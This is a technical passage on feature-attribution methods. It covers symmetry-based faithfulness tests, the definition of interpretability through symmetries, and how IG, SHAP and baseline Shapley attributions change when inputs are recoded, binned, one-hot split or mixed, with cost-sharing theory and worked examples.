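A model's symmetries are the transformations of the input that leave its output unchanged. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that a faithful explanation must respect these symmetries. In their heartbeat example, the heatmap shifts with the recording, but the list of influential training examples stays the same. A list of the concepts present, such as the types of abnormal beat that cardiologists distinguish, should also stay the same.

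Their two scores average over a finite group $G$ of symmetries:

$$\text{Inv}_G(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(gx),\, e(x)\big], \qquad \text{Equiv}_G(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(gx),\, g\,e(x)\big]$$

$gx$ is the transformed input, and $s$ measures how similar two explanations are. For yes-or-no answers about concepts, $s$ is the share of answers that match. For lists of real numbers, $s$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a heatmap over four pixels is (0, 3, 1, 0) and the picture moves one pixel to the right. The heatmap should become (0, 0, 3, 1), which would give a similarity of 1. If the heatmap doesn't move, the similarity is 0.3.

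The gradient passes for any symmetry that preserves lengths, such as a rotation or a reordering of the features. If $f(Px) = f(x)$ for a matrix $P$, the chain rule gives

$$P^T\, \nabla f(Px) = \nabla f(x)$$

For such a $P$, the transpose $P^T$ is also the inverse, so $\nabla f(Px) = P\,\nabla f(x)$, and the gradient transforms the same way as the input. IG multiplies each feature's slope by that feature's distance from the baseline, so its proof works only if $P$ just reorders the features. The proof also requires a baseline that $P$ leaves unchanged. If $P$ shifts an image, for example, an all-black baseline meets this requirement but a picture of a shoe does not.

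The restriction to reorderings matters because explanations can respond differently to other symmetries. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ has the symmetry $x \to -x$. With a zero baseline, IG gives 4 at both $x = 2$ and $x = -2$, while the gradient changes sign with the input, from 4 to −4. IG correctly assigns the same credit to both inputs, because each raises the output from 0 to 4. Even when the model's symmetries are known, someone still has to decide how each kind of explanation should respond to them.

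The condition on the baseline seems to conflict with the advice for re-encodings, but they cover different changes. A re-encoding rewrites every picture, including the baseline, while a symmetry moves the shirt and leaves the baseline in place. A baseline made of each pixel's own average adjusts to any change of units. But the average of many centred pictures of clothes is a blurred shape in the middle, which would change if shifted. If the baseline is shifted along with the shirt, IG passes with any baseline. On the contrastive view, the heatmap may change when only the shirt moves because the question has changed.

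### Tests on seven datasets

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested 12 explanation methods on classifiers with known symmetries.

| Data | Model | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings | Convolutional network | Shifts in time |
| Molecules | Graph network | Renumbering the atoms |
| 3D objects, as 1,000 points each | Deep Set, which pools the points | Reordering the points |
| Film reviews | Word-count network | Reordering the words |
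| Pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST) | Convolutional network | Shifts across a black margin |
| Photographs (CIFAR100 and STL10) | Residual networks | Quarter turns and reflections, only approximately |

Two attribution methods that use random baselines, Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, consistently failed. In one case, a transformation left the probability a classifier gave a T-shirt unchanged but changed Gradient SHAP's heatmap. Influence functions, which estimate how each training example affected the error on the input, always passed because the error is the same for both versions of the input. Methods that use a hidden layer's activations passed only if the symmetry left those activations unchanged. The early layers of a convolutional network don't meet this condition, because their activations shift with the image until a pooling step averages them over all positions.

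If an explanation should stay the same when the input is transformed but doesn't, averaging it over all transformed copies of the input can fix this. The average stays the same because transforming the input only reorders the terms being averaged. For a concept detector, the average is the fraction of copies in which it finds the concept. But averaging a heatmap over every possible shift would ruin it by spreading the credit evenly across the picture.

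Attributions did much worse for models that are only nearly symmetric. As the residual networks trained on photographs, their predictions stayed almost invariant while their gradients lost their equivariance. The same happened with convolutional networks that lacked the pooling step and were trained on randomly shifted copies. Crabbé and van der Schaar expect a faithful explanation of a nearly invariant model to keep a high score, but gradients need not, because two functions can have almost equal outputs and very different slopes. A heatmap that does not move with the picture may therefore correctly describe a model that relies on different pixels in different places.

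Researchers have since disagreed about whether to fix the model or its attributions. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) treats the model as the problem and trains it to base its predictions on corresponding parts of the original and transformed pictures. *DAVE* (2026) keeps the model fixed and suppresses whatever in a vision transformer's attributions does not move with the image under small shifts. This gives cleaner heatmaps, but if the model does treat positions differently, the suppressed part may accurately describe its behavior. Training the model avoids that problem but changes the model being explained, and a high equivariance score afterwards is no longer independent evidence for the attribution method.

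Either way, we first need to know which symmetries a model has. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, point out that training on transformed data does not guarantee a symmetry. They test for a symmetry inside the network by checking how well the activations for an input and its transformed copy determine each other. Across architectures and tasks, training on transformed copies usually made these activations more consistent with each other. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds known symmetries into a sparse autoencoder, a tool that looks for concepts in a network's activations. In tests with shapes, probes trained on this autoencoder's outputs did better than probes trained on the outputs of ordinary ones.

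This approach is of little use for the temperature model or a patient's record. Crabbé and van der Schaar exclude tables of unrelated features because their definitions need data with a structure, such as a grid of pixels or a sequence in time. A patient's record has no such structure, so swapping the patient's age and blood pressure is not a symmetry.

### Four symmetries relative to a user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that the usual definitions of interpretability, such as "a user can predict what the model will do", provide no way to test whether a model is interpretable and no guidance for building one that is. They instead propose four conditions that a model must meet to be interpretable for a given person.

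Inference equivariance means that the user can predict the model's outputs. Suppose a model receives the code (0, 0) and outputs 1, and a user reads the code as "not round, not black" and the output as "accept". The condition holds if the user, told only "not round, not black", also concludes "accept", and if the user's conclusion matches the model's output for every other input too. Checking every input is feasible only for the smallest models, since even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $10^{30}$.

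Information invariance makes the check manageable. It requires a summary that is much smaller than the input but keeps everything relevant to the output. For example, if a model only reports whether more than 50 of the 100 pixels are white, the number of white pixels is such a summary. It has 101 possible values, and rearranging the pixels changes neither the summary nor the output.

Concept-closure invariance requires the model and the user to apply each word to the same objects, so what the model labels "red" must be what the user calls red. Translation has the same requirement, which is why "black" can be translated into French as "noir" but not as "un".

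Structural invariance requires the model to combine concepts in a way the user can reason about. Take a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two switches is on. A student who can reason only with weighted sums cannot represent it. For any weighted sum $s$,

$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1)$$

so the two values on the left cannot both be higher than the two on the right. A researcher who can also work with functions that bend could use $x_1 + x_2 - 2\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which gives the right answer in all four cases. The model is interpretable for the researcher and not for the student.

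Barbiero and colleagues say that feature attribution fails information invariance because it gives one number per original feature and does not guarantee a smaller summary. A user who wants to predict the model's output still has to consider all the original inputs. In the pixel-counting model, for example, baseline Shapley with a black baseline gives each white pixel in a picture with 60 of them 1/60 of the credit, and a user could not work out the threshold of 50 from those numbers.

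But the list of attributions is still true, because it correctly divides up the difference in the network's output between this picture and a black one. It isn't meant to predict the output for other pictures. The argument counts against using attributions to certify that people can understand a model, but not against the attributions' faithfulness.

They also answer the objection that interpretability depends too much on the user to have a universal definition. Three of their four conditions, all but information invariance, refer explicitly to a person, so the definition can be the same for everyone even though what counts as interpretable differs from person to person. They answer doubts about whether four conditions are enough by saying that researchers can add more.

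### From symmetries to a recipe for models

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a procedure. It starts with premises about what a particular user needs, derives symmetries from them, and expresses each symmetry as a measurable constraint. Developers can then penalise violations during training, or guarantee the constraint for all inputs by building it into the architecture.

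Their example of a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time leads to three symmetries. If a change makes an apple look bigger to the user, the model's score for "size" must rise too. A change that affects none of the shared concepts, such as turning the apple upside down, must not affect the output. And the output must depend on the concepts through a family of functions that the user can handle. A symmetry can define this family too. Linear functions, for example, are those that stay the same when we replace each value with the average of the values at equal distances on either side. For $c^2$, the average at distance $\delta$ is $c^2 + \delta^2$, so $c^2$ is not in the family.

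By this standard, the popular attribution methods LIME and SHAP fail all three conditions. They explain a network whose computation is unconstrained, and they treat the input features as the user's concepts, which is reasonable for age or blood pressure but not for pixels.

One test showed a failure of shared vocabulary. Barbiero and colleagues coloured a handwritten digit in increasing shades of red and asked two vision-language models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, which of two copies was redder. Both made many mistakes, and their answers could depend on which copy came first. But Moondream2's image encoder contained the right information, since the researchers recovered the correct order perfectly by matching each test image to its nearest neighbour in a sorted set of examples.

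They test whether outputs depend only on concepts by measuring how much of the output's gradient lies outside the directions in which the concepts change. This violation ranges from 0 to 1. With one output and one concept, it is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. It was above 0.8 when they treated Qwen2.5's written reasoning as the concepts behind its answers. In Steerling-8B, the language model built around human-readable concepts, about 500 of some 33,000 labelled concepts were enough to bring it below 0.1.

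The size of these figures depends on the units of the inputs, a weakness that measurement theorists would recognise. Let the concept be $x_1$ and the output $x_1 + x_2$. The gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the violation is 0.5. If we record $x_2$ in units a tenth as large, the output's gradient becomes (1, 0.1) and the violation falls to 0.01, although the model still depends on $x_2$ exactly as before. Changing the units does not affect whether the violation is zero, but a figure such as 0.8 needs to be reported with the coordinates used to compute it.

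Finally, they argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. They trained small language models on simple stories with 623 concepts. A model that predicted the next word from concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of uncertainty, where lower is better) of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, an extra path for information the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. In their own design, the residual cannot interfere with how the concept part learns, but when they switched it off, perplexity returned to roughly the level of the concept-only model. A capable network can therefore have a readable part, but much of its capability comes from the part that users cannot read.

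### The causal critique

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, agree that researchers should state which changes an explanation ignores. They want causal evidence to determine which changes those are. An experiment rules out some accounts of a model, and the remaining accounts that it cannot tell apart form an equivalence class. The experiment supports only the claims that all accounts in that class share.

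They raise two objections to defining interpretability by symmetries. First, the definition does not specify how a broken symmetry leads to a concrete failure. If a model violates information invariance, it is unclear whether a user will mispredict it, fail to steer it, or notice nothing. Second, symmetries chosen to suit people may hide structure that affects the model's behaviour but fits no human concept. This is an example of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. They add that describing what a model contains may require new words.

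*The Standard Interpretable Model* does not reply directly to either objection, but some of its experiments bear on both. In the story models, an unconstrained residual broke the rule that outputs depend only on concepts, and the effect of changing a concept fell to about a third of its size in the concept-only model. Breaking a symmetry led to a specific failure in this case, weaker control, but this is one comparison on small models and is not evidence about the other symmetries. The residual also partly answers the worry about hidden structure, because switching it off shows how much the concepts miss, though it doesn't identify what is missing.

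Joshi and colleagues also make the invariances depend on the task. For each use of a model's internal representations, they suggest the weakest guarantee that use may need.

| Task | What must stay fixed | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a property with a simple classifier | Whether a flat boundary can separate the cases | Any invertible affine map of the coordinates |
| Steering the model towards a concept | The group of coordinates that carries the concept | Mixing within the group |
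| Editing a piece of knowledge | Each individual coordinate | Order and scale |

Someone who only wants to detect refusals can therefore accept a description that would be useless for editing one fact. They list which guarantees are enough in practice as an open question for future experiments.

### Who fixes the list of changes

In measurement theory, the scientist chooses a structure and has no further choice after that. For example, a scientist who squares the lengths of rods has to give up representing how the rods join end to end. Barbiero and colleagues partly follow this order. They compare changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, and hold that once the premises are fixed, how interpretable a model is can be determined formally, without a user study.

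The difference is that their premises describe the reader as well as the model. The student's preference for weighted sums does not change how the two switches determine the output. It is a good reason to give the student another model, or to teach the student about nonlinear functions, but it cannot make a weighted sum a true account of this model.

The user's choices can also contradict each other. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, concept scores are ordinal, because only the direction in which a score changes has meaning and the amount is a convention, like a unit. But the leading example of a family that users can handle is the linear functions, and a function that is linear on one ordinal scale may not be linear on another. Squares of width 1, 2 and 3 have areas of 1, 4 and 9, so width and area put them in the same order. A model whose output is twice the area is linear in size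 if "size" means area and quadratic if it means width. "The output is linear in size" is therefore meaningless in Suppes's sense until the user can also compare differences in size. A requirement that the output never falls as size increases would be meaningful without those comparisons.

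## How far input re-encodings may go

A dataset can store the size of a square as its width or its area. Each number determines the other, so an engineer can adapt a model to take either one and give the same output for every square. An attribution that stays the same under shifts, changes of unit and sign flips may still change when area replaces width, because squaring is none of these. Analysts routinely change inputs more than this when they group ages into bands, give each occupation its own column, or replace correlated measurements with combinations of them.

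| Re-encoding | Example | Can one recover the old values? | Are the features still the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one recoding of a feature | Width becomes area | Yes | Yes |
| Many-to-one recoding | All ages under 41 become one number | No | Yes, but coarser |
| Splitting a feature | "Smoker" becomes two columns, "yes" and "no" | Yes | No, one becomes several |
| Mixing features | Two thicknesses become their sum and difference | Yes | No, each new one combines old ones |

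### Increasing recodings

Economists have studied one-to-one recodings in the theory of cost sharing, where people's demands take the place of features. Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, proposed the ordinality axiom, which requires that the shares stay the same under essentially all increasing transformations of the scales that measure the demands. For attributions, let $h$ recode each feature by an increasing function of its own. The axiom then says

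$$A(x, x', f) = A\big(h(x),\, h(x'),\, f \circ h^{-1}\big)$$

Affine scale invariance requires the same only for shifts, changes of unit and sign flips. Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, stresses the difference between the two requirements. A rule that gives the same shares in kilos and in tons may still give different shares on a nonlinear scale.

Sprumont based an axiomatic characterization of the Shapley–Shubik cost-sharing rule on ordinality, and noted that the Aumann–Shapley rule violates it. Sundararajan and Najmi show that baseline Shapley generalizes Shapley–Shubik and IG generalizes Aumann–Shapley. Each pair coincides when the baseline is zero.

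Wang and Zhu (2002), in *Ordinal proportional cost sharing*, repeat an example of Sprumont's. Two people travel to the same destination from distances $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the joint cost is

$$C(t_1, t_2) = t_1 + \sqrt{t_2} + t_1\sqrt{t_2}$$

At distances (1, 1) the cost is 3, and Aumann–Shapley divides it into 5/3 and 4/3. If we describe the same journeys by travel time instead, the cost becomes $t_1 + t_2 + t_1 t_2$ and the shares become 3/2 and 3/2. Shapley–Shubik gives 3/2 and 3/2 on both scales, because it uses only the costs of 1 for each journey alone and 3 for both. Gradient times input also changes with the scale, giving (2, 1) for distances and (2, 2) for times, and the two results still differ after the second is scaled to a total of 3.

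The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ shows how far the credit can move. For the input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), IG gives (1, 0). Now store the second feature as $u = \sqrt{x_2}$ and adjust the function to $\min(x_1, u^2)$. IG moves $u$ evenly from 0 to $\sqrt{3}$, so at step $\alpha$ the features are

$$x_1 = \alpha, \qquad x_2 = u^2 = 3\alpha^2$$

$x_2$ is smaller than $x_1$ until $\alpha = 1/3$, so it gets the credit for the output's rise from 0 to 1/3. After that, $x_1$ is smaller and gets the remaining 2/3. Higher roots keep $x_2$ small for longer.

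| Code for $x_2$ | $x_2$ at step $\alpha$ | IG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | $3\alpha$ | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Square root | $3\alpha^2$ | (0.67, 0.33) | (½, ½) |
| Cube root | $3\alpha^3$ | (0.42, 0.58) | (½, ½) |
| Tenth root | $3\alpha^{10}$ | (0.11, 0.89) | (½, ½) |
| Hundredth root | $3\alpha^{100}$ | (0.01, 0.99) | (½, ½) |

The claim "$x_1$ contributed more than $x_2$" is therefore true in some encodings and false in others, even though every encoding maps the baseline correctly. Baseline Shapley attributions stay the same because they depend only on the model's outputs for mixtures of baseline and actual values, and recoding doesn't change those outputs.

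### Why recoding bends the path

A straight line in the new encoding is usually a curve in the old one. By the chain rule, IG in the new encoding equals the path method that follows this curve in the old encoding:

$$\gamma_i(\alpha) = h_i^{-1}\big((1-\alpha)\,h_i(x'_i) + \alpha\,h_i(x_i)\big)$$

Conversely, re-encoding can straighten any smooth path on which every feature strictly increases from its baseline value to its actual value. If we replace each feature value with the time at which the path reaches it, all the features increase at the same constant rate. Choosing an encoding for IG thus amounts to choosing a path, so we can't defend the straight line as neutral without first defending the encoding.

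Re-encoding can change IG's attributions only by changing how fast the features move relative to each other along the path. If we store both features of the example as square roots, they move as $x_1 = \alpha^2$ and $x_2 = 3\alpha^2$. They still trace the original line, so IG gives (1, 0) again. For the same reason, raising all pixel values to the same power makes no difference with a baseline of zeros, but it can with a grey baseline.

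A bent path changes the attributions only if features interact. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, give the argument. Suppose the model is a sum of separate functions of single features,

$$f(x) = b + g_1(x_1) + \cdots + g_n(x_n)$$

The slope for $x_i$ then depends only on $x_i$, so every path gives that feature $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$. The temperature model $f(C, H) = 0.5\,C + H$ is of this kind, so IG would still give 1 to the temperature and 4 to $H$ if we stored the temperature as the logarithm of its value in kelvins. When features do interact, bending the path can only move credit between features, because completeness fixes the total. If the bend comes from recoding features one at a time, a feature that equals its baseline value never moves along the path, so it still gets no credit.

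Kavak and Wachinger also tested whether curved paths improve explanations of image classifiers. Some recent methods use image generators to produce the pictures between baseline and input, which are meant to look more natural than a blend of the two. Kavak and Wachinger replaced these generated paths with straight lines between the same endpoints, on three datasets and two kinds of classifier, and the attributions scored as well or better. Straight lines averaged over baselines of random noise ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. However, the coarse-to-fine paths of Spectral IG raised scores in the comparison of baselines described earlier, so the choice of path can matter.

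### When a nonlinear recoding is admissible

IG relies on all features being halfway to their actual values at the same moment. "Halfway" has a definite meaning for temperature because it doesn't depend on the unit. 5 °C is halfway between 0 °C and 10 °C, and the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 41 °F, is halfway between 32 °F and 50 °F. A pain score that only ranks patients has no definite halfway point. For a square that grows from nothing to a width of 2, halfway is a width of 1 if we store widths and about 1.41 if we store areas.

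| What the feature's numbers represent | Admissible one-to-one changes | IG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes without an order, such as blood groups | Any renumbering | No definite value | Same |
| An order, such as a pain score | Any increasing function | Can change if features interact | Same |
| Comparable gaps, such as degrees Celsius | Shift and change of unit | Same | Same |

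The table assumes that the baseline is re-encoded along with the input. Baseline Shapley passes even for categorical features such as blood group, since the proof requires only that different values get different codes. IG has no definite value for such features because its path would pass through codes, such as 1.5, that represent no blood group.

The difficult features are those whose gaps can be compared in more than one way. A $1,000 rise in income is the same step for everyone when income is measured in dollars, while a 10% rise is the same step when it is measured in log dollars. If an analyst wants to follow income as it grows by equal dollar amounts, taking logarithms isn't admissible because it loses the equal spacing of those amounts. If the model's designers chose dollars only because the data came that way, the IG attributions depend on an arbitrary encoding. As with baselines,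 the remedy is to state the encoding along with the attribution.

Transporting the baseline can also fail. Zero has no logarithm, so an analyst who compares an applicant with someone who earns nothing can't make that comparison on the logarithmic scale. A rule that picks the average income as the baseline fails too, because the average of the logarithms is generally not the logarithm of the average. The median of an odd number of incomes does work, since an increasing function keeps the same person in the middle.

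### The price of ordinality

Ordinality leaves few methods to choose from. Wang (2003), in *Simple random order methods to share costs*, proves that, among additive rules that satisfy dummy, the ordinal ones are exactly the simple random order methods. These methods add people one at a time, charge each person the resulting increase in cost, and average over orders, possibly with unequal weights. The weights may depend on who has a demand above zero, but not on the size of the demands. Requiring symmetry as well fixes the weights and leaves only Shapley–Shubik. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, matches this rule to random priority rationing, in which people draw lots for their places in a queue, so their order does not depend on the units in which anyone measures demand.

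The theorem also shows that baseline Shapley's main drawback follows from the ordinality axiom. A method that adds features one at a time has to evaluate the model on mixtures of the input and the baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi note can be unrealistic. With a black baseline, IG uses darker versions of the whole photograph, while baseline Shapley uses pictures in which some pixels are black and the rest are unchanged. For a patient aged 80 and a baseline patient aged 20, baseline Shapley's inputs include a 20-year-old with the bones of an 80-year-old. Anyone who wants linearity, dummy and ordinality must accept such inputs, because an increasing recoding can move every value strictly between those of the two patients.

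IG's defenders rely instead on proportionality, which requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature gets credit in proportion to its value. But if we store one of two investments as its square root, the sum of the stored numbers no longer measures anything.

No linear method that satisfies dummy can be both ordinal and proportional. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, prove that Aumann–Shapley is the only linear method satisfying dummy that is both proportional and invariant to units. Every ordinal method is invariant to units, so an ordinal and proportional method would have to be Aumann–Shapley, which isn't ordinal.

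They also prove that invariance to units and demand monotonicity leave only averages over orders. IG violates demand monotonicity, since raising a feature can lower its attribution even if it never lowers the output. An example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline:

| Input | Output | IG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) | 0.9 | (0, 0.9) | (0.45, 0.45) |
| (1, 1.1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

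Raising $x_2$ from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the output but reduces $x_2$'s credit to zero. In cost sharing this is a serious fault, since people could pay less by demanding more. This incentive does not arise when the feature is a blood pressure reading, and one can defend IG's answer by saying that $x_2$ stops limiting the output as soon as it passes 1. Sundararajan and Najmi find it reasonable to give the credit to the critical feature. The defence is weaker if the explanation goes to a loan applicant, who would see that saving more improved the score but reduced the credit for savings to zero.

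Without linearity, a method can be both ordinal and proportional. Sprumont defined one for two people, and Wang and Zhu extended it to any number. It recodes the features so that the cost rises at a rate of 1 in every feature along the line from zero to the demands, then divides the cost in proportion to the recoded demands. For $C = t_1^2 + t_2^3$, the new codes are $t_1^2$ and $t_2^3$, so demands of (2, 1) get shares of 4 and 1. The method is ordinal because every encoding of the same problem leads to the same recoded version.

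But if the function ignores a feature, its slope in that feature is zero under every encoding, so no re-encoding can raise the slope to 1. Wang and Zhu's existence theorem assumes that all slopes are positive and stay between fixed bounds. A ReLU network doesn't meet this condition because its output is flat in some places and falls in others.

### Binning ages and merging categories

Studies of many-to-one recodings mostly use SHAP, a package that computes Shapley values against a background sample. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on census data from 46,144 people in Virginia to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature. Hwang and colleagues then divided the ages into 12 equal-width bands and replaced each age with the median age of its band.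 The same classifier still predicted a low income for that person, but the same explainer now ranked age fifth.

In other experiments, the researchers trained a new classifier for each set of age bands. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. The average importance of age grew with the number of bands. The researchers also merged racial categories. In a second dataset, about public health insurance, combining the Black and White categories reduced the importance of race to close to zero.

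SHAP's results also vary by chance, because it usually examines only a random sample of feature combinations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) first measures this variation. Patel trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on a 1994 census dataset and kept it fixed. Patel then grouped the ages into 3, 5 or 10 bands, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its band. Patel explained the same 120 people's predictions with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the input. The noise floor is how much age's attribution changes when only the explainer's random numbers change.

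| Age bands | SHAP: change ÷ noise floor | LIME: change ÷ noise floor | SHAP: rank correlation with unbanded ages | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 0.979 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 0.993 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 1.000 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.2 | 0.993 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.993 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.8% |

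SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its noise in all six cases, while LIME's clearly did so only with three bands of equal width. The feature rankings barely changed, and the top three features for the typical person stayed the same in every case.

This result is compatible with the 20 places that Hwang and colleagues found. Their figure is the largest movement for any person, while Patel's are medians. Hwang and colleagues also retrained the classifier, whereas Patel's main experiment kept it fixed. When Patel trained a second forest on banded ages, SHAP's attributions moved about twice as much as with the fixed forest. Even with the fixed forest, age changed rank for 80% of people in the coarsest case.

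LIME's steadier attributions are not necessarily better. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so any change in that difference must change some feature's attribution. LIME's linear model can absorb the change in its constant term, and it may also smooth over the jumps between bands.

Neither study tests an invariance in the sense of measurement theory, because the re-encodings merge different input values. If a model gave different outputs for ages 23 and 35, and both ages are now encoded as the same number, no adjusted model can reproduce both outputs. In Patel's coarsest case, the forest receives an age of 29 for everyone under about 41.

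Patel proves that SHAP then explains exactly this other person. Let $q$ replace each age with its midpoint, and let $\text{mix}(x, b, S)$ be the person who has $x$'s values for the features in $S$ and the background person $b$'s values for the rest. Since $q$ acts on one feature at a time, it makes no difference whether we mix first or band first:

$$q\big(\text{mix}(x, b, S)\big) = \text{mix}\big(q(x),\, q(b),\, S\big)$$

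SHAP evaluates the model only on such mixtures. For a background sample $B$, therefore,

$$\text{SHAP}(f \circ q;\; x,\; B) = \text{SHAP}(f;\; q(x),\; q(B))$$

The left side explains the forest with a banding step in front of it. The right side explains the unchanged forest for a person whose age is the midpoint, compared with background people whose ages are also midpoints. The attributions changed because the question was different, and faithful attributions may well change in that case.

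The same identity proves that SHAP passes the test for one-to-one recodings. If $h$ recodes the features and $g = f \circ h^{-1}$ is the adjusted model, then $g \circ h = f$. Substituting $g$ and $h$ for $f$ and $q$ shows that SHAP gives the same values for $f$ at $x$ and for $g$ at $h(x)$, provided that $h$ is also applied to the background sample.

Banding is admissible only when the bands keep every distinction the model uses. For example, if a decision tree splits age only at under 30 and over 50, it already treats all ages between 30 and 50 alike. With bands that respect those limits, an adjusted tree can give everyone the old output, and by the identity the SHAP values stay the same. This is a fair test of an explainer, but the tester has to check that the outputs are equal, not just the decisions. In Patel's six cases, between 45% and 94% of people had a change in SHAP's age attribution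 well above the noise while their predicted class stayed the same, and the size of the change correlated with how much their predicted probability moved.

A bank that reports "age was only the fifth most important factor" should therefore say how it grouped the ages before computing the explanation. Some software groups them automatically. By default, LIME divides every continuous feature into quartiles, and Patel had to switch this off to compare banded ages with unbanded ones.

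### Splitting one feature into several

Many models can't use a category such as "occupation" directly, so engineers use one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value its own column, with a 1 for the value that applies and 0 elsewhere. This loses no information, but it turns one attribution into several. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a non-smoker has a low predicted risk of lung cancer. An explanation may attribute the low risk to "smoker = no" being 1 and again to "smoker = yes" being 0. Hwang and colleagues add up the attributions of such columns to get the total for the feature.

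The natural requirement is that this total should equal the attribution of the unsplit feature, but adding up doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a model multiplies smoking $s$ by another risk factor $z$, and both go from 0 to 1. IG and baseline Shapley give each of them half the credit. Now replace $s$ with the columns $y$ for "yes", which goes from 0 to 1, and $n$ for "no", which goes from 1 to 0. The models

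$$y\,z \qquad \text{and} \qquad y\,(1-n)\,z$$

agree on every real person. In the first, smoking still gets half the credit. In the second, all three columns have to change before the output rises, so each gets a third under either method, and smoking's total is two thirds. The models differ only for impossible people, such as one with a 1 in both columns, and both methods use the outputs for such people.

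For baseline Shapley, switching all of a feature's columns together avoids the impossible records and gives smoking half the credit in both models. Patel did this by putting the one-hot step inside the model, so the explainers received 12 features instead of 106 columns. Otherwise occupation would have had 15 attributions, and LIME would have generated records with two occupations or none. Grouping the columns is not enough for IG, because its path still passes through inputs that are half smoker and half non-smoker.

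IG does better when someone splits an amount than when they split a category. Suppose a model outputs $a^2 b$, where $a$ is how many packs of cigarettes someone smokes a day and $b$ is how many decades they have smoked. With $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and a baseline of zero, the output is 4. We can also record the packs smoked before noon ($a_1 = 1$) and after noon ($a_2 = 1$) separately, and use the model $(a_1 + a_2)^2\, b$.

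| | IG: packs, decades | Baseline Shapley: packs, decades |
|---|---|---|
| Packs as one feature | 8/3, 4/3 | 2, 2 |
| Packs as two features, then added up | 8/3, 4/3 | 7/3, 5/3 |

IG gives the packs the same total whether they count as one feature or two, because the slope is the same for both parts and only the sum of their distances from the baseline matters. Baseline Shapley gives them more credit when they count as two features, because it treats each part as a separate player. An analyst using Baseline Shapley could therefore make smoking look more important by recording it in more detail.

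Sprumont (2005), in *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, turned this into a theorem for demands in whole units. Aumann–Shapley is the only rule that satisfies additivity and dummy and never lets people gain by splitting or merging their demands. Sundararajan and Najmi's account of how IG relates to baseline Shapley makes the result less surprising. If we divide every feature's change into many small equal steps and apply baseline Shapley with each step as a separate feature, each original feature's total approaches its IG attribution as the steps get smaller, provided the function is smooth. IG is in this sense the limit of ever finer splitting, so further splitting doesn't affect it.

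Each method is thus invariant to one kind of re-encoding and sensitive to another. Invariance to recoding is more useful when the features are categories or rankings, which have no natural parts, while invariance to splitting is more useful when they are amounts that someone could have recorded in more or less detail.

### Mixing features

Mixing features changes the attributions even for a linear model. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. IG and baseline Shapley give each feature 1. If we re-encode the input as the sum and difference of the features, the output equals the sum, so the sum gets 2 and the difference gets 0.

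In *Covariance Eigenspace Provides Latent Attribution of Longitudinal Effects in Brain Age Gap* (Scheffel and Sihag, 2026), the same thing happens with real data. The study's network estimates a person's age from the thickness of 68 regions of the brain's outer layer. The brain age gap is how much older a brain looks than expected for the person's age. Among 464 people with mild cognitive impairment, the gap grew 0.375 years per year faster in those with deposits of the protein amyloid, after statistical adjustments. Scheffel and Sihag used IG to find which inputs this difference came from.

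They computed the attributions once for the 68 regions and once for 68 eigenvectors of the regions' covariance matrix. Each eigenvector is a pattern of regions that tend to be thick or thin together. Let $d$ be the difference between a scan and the baseline, and $\bar g$ the average gradient on the straight line between them. The attributions of region $r$ and of eigenvector $v_k$ are

$$I_r = d_r\, \bar g_r, \qquad I_k = (v_k^T d)\,(v_k^T \bar g)$$

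Both sets of attributions add up to $d^T \bar g$ and differ only in how they divide that total. Changing to eigenvectors is a rotation, which keeps straight lines straight, so IG follows the same path through the same scans in both cases.

The leading eigenvector accounted for 83.2% of the difference between the groups, while no single region accounted for more than 7.7%. All 68 regions contribute to this eigenvector in the same direction, so a change across the whole surface appears as one large contribution from an eigenvector or as many small contributions from regions. Whether one component explains most of the effect therefore depends on which description is used.

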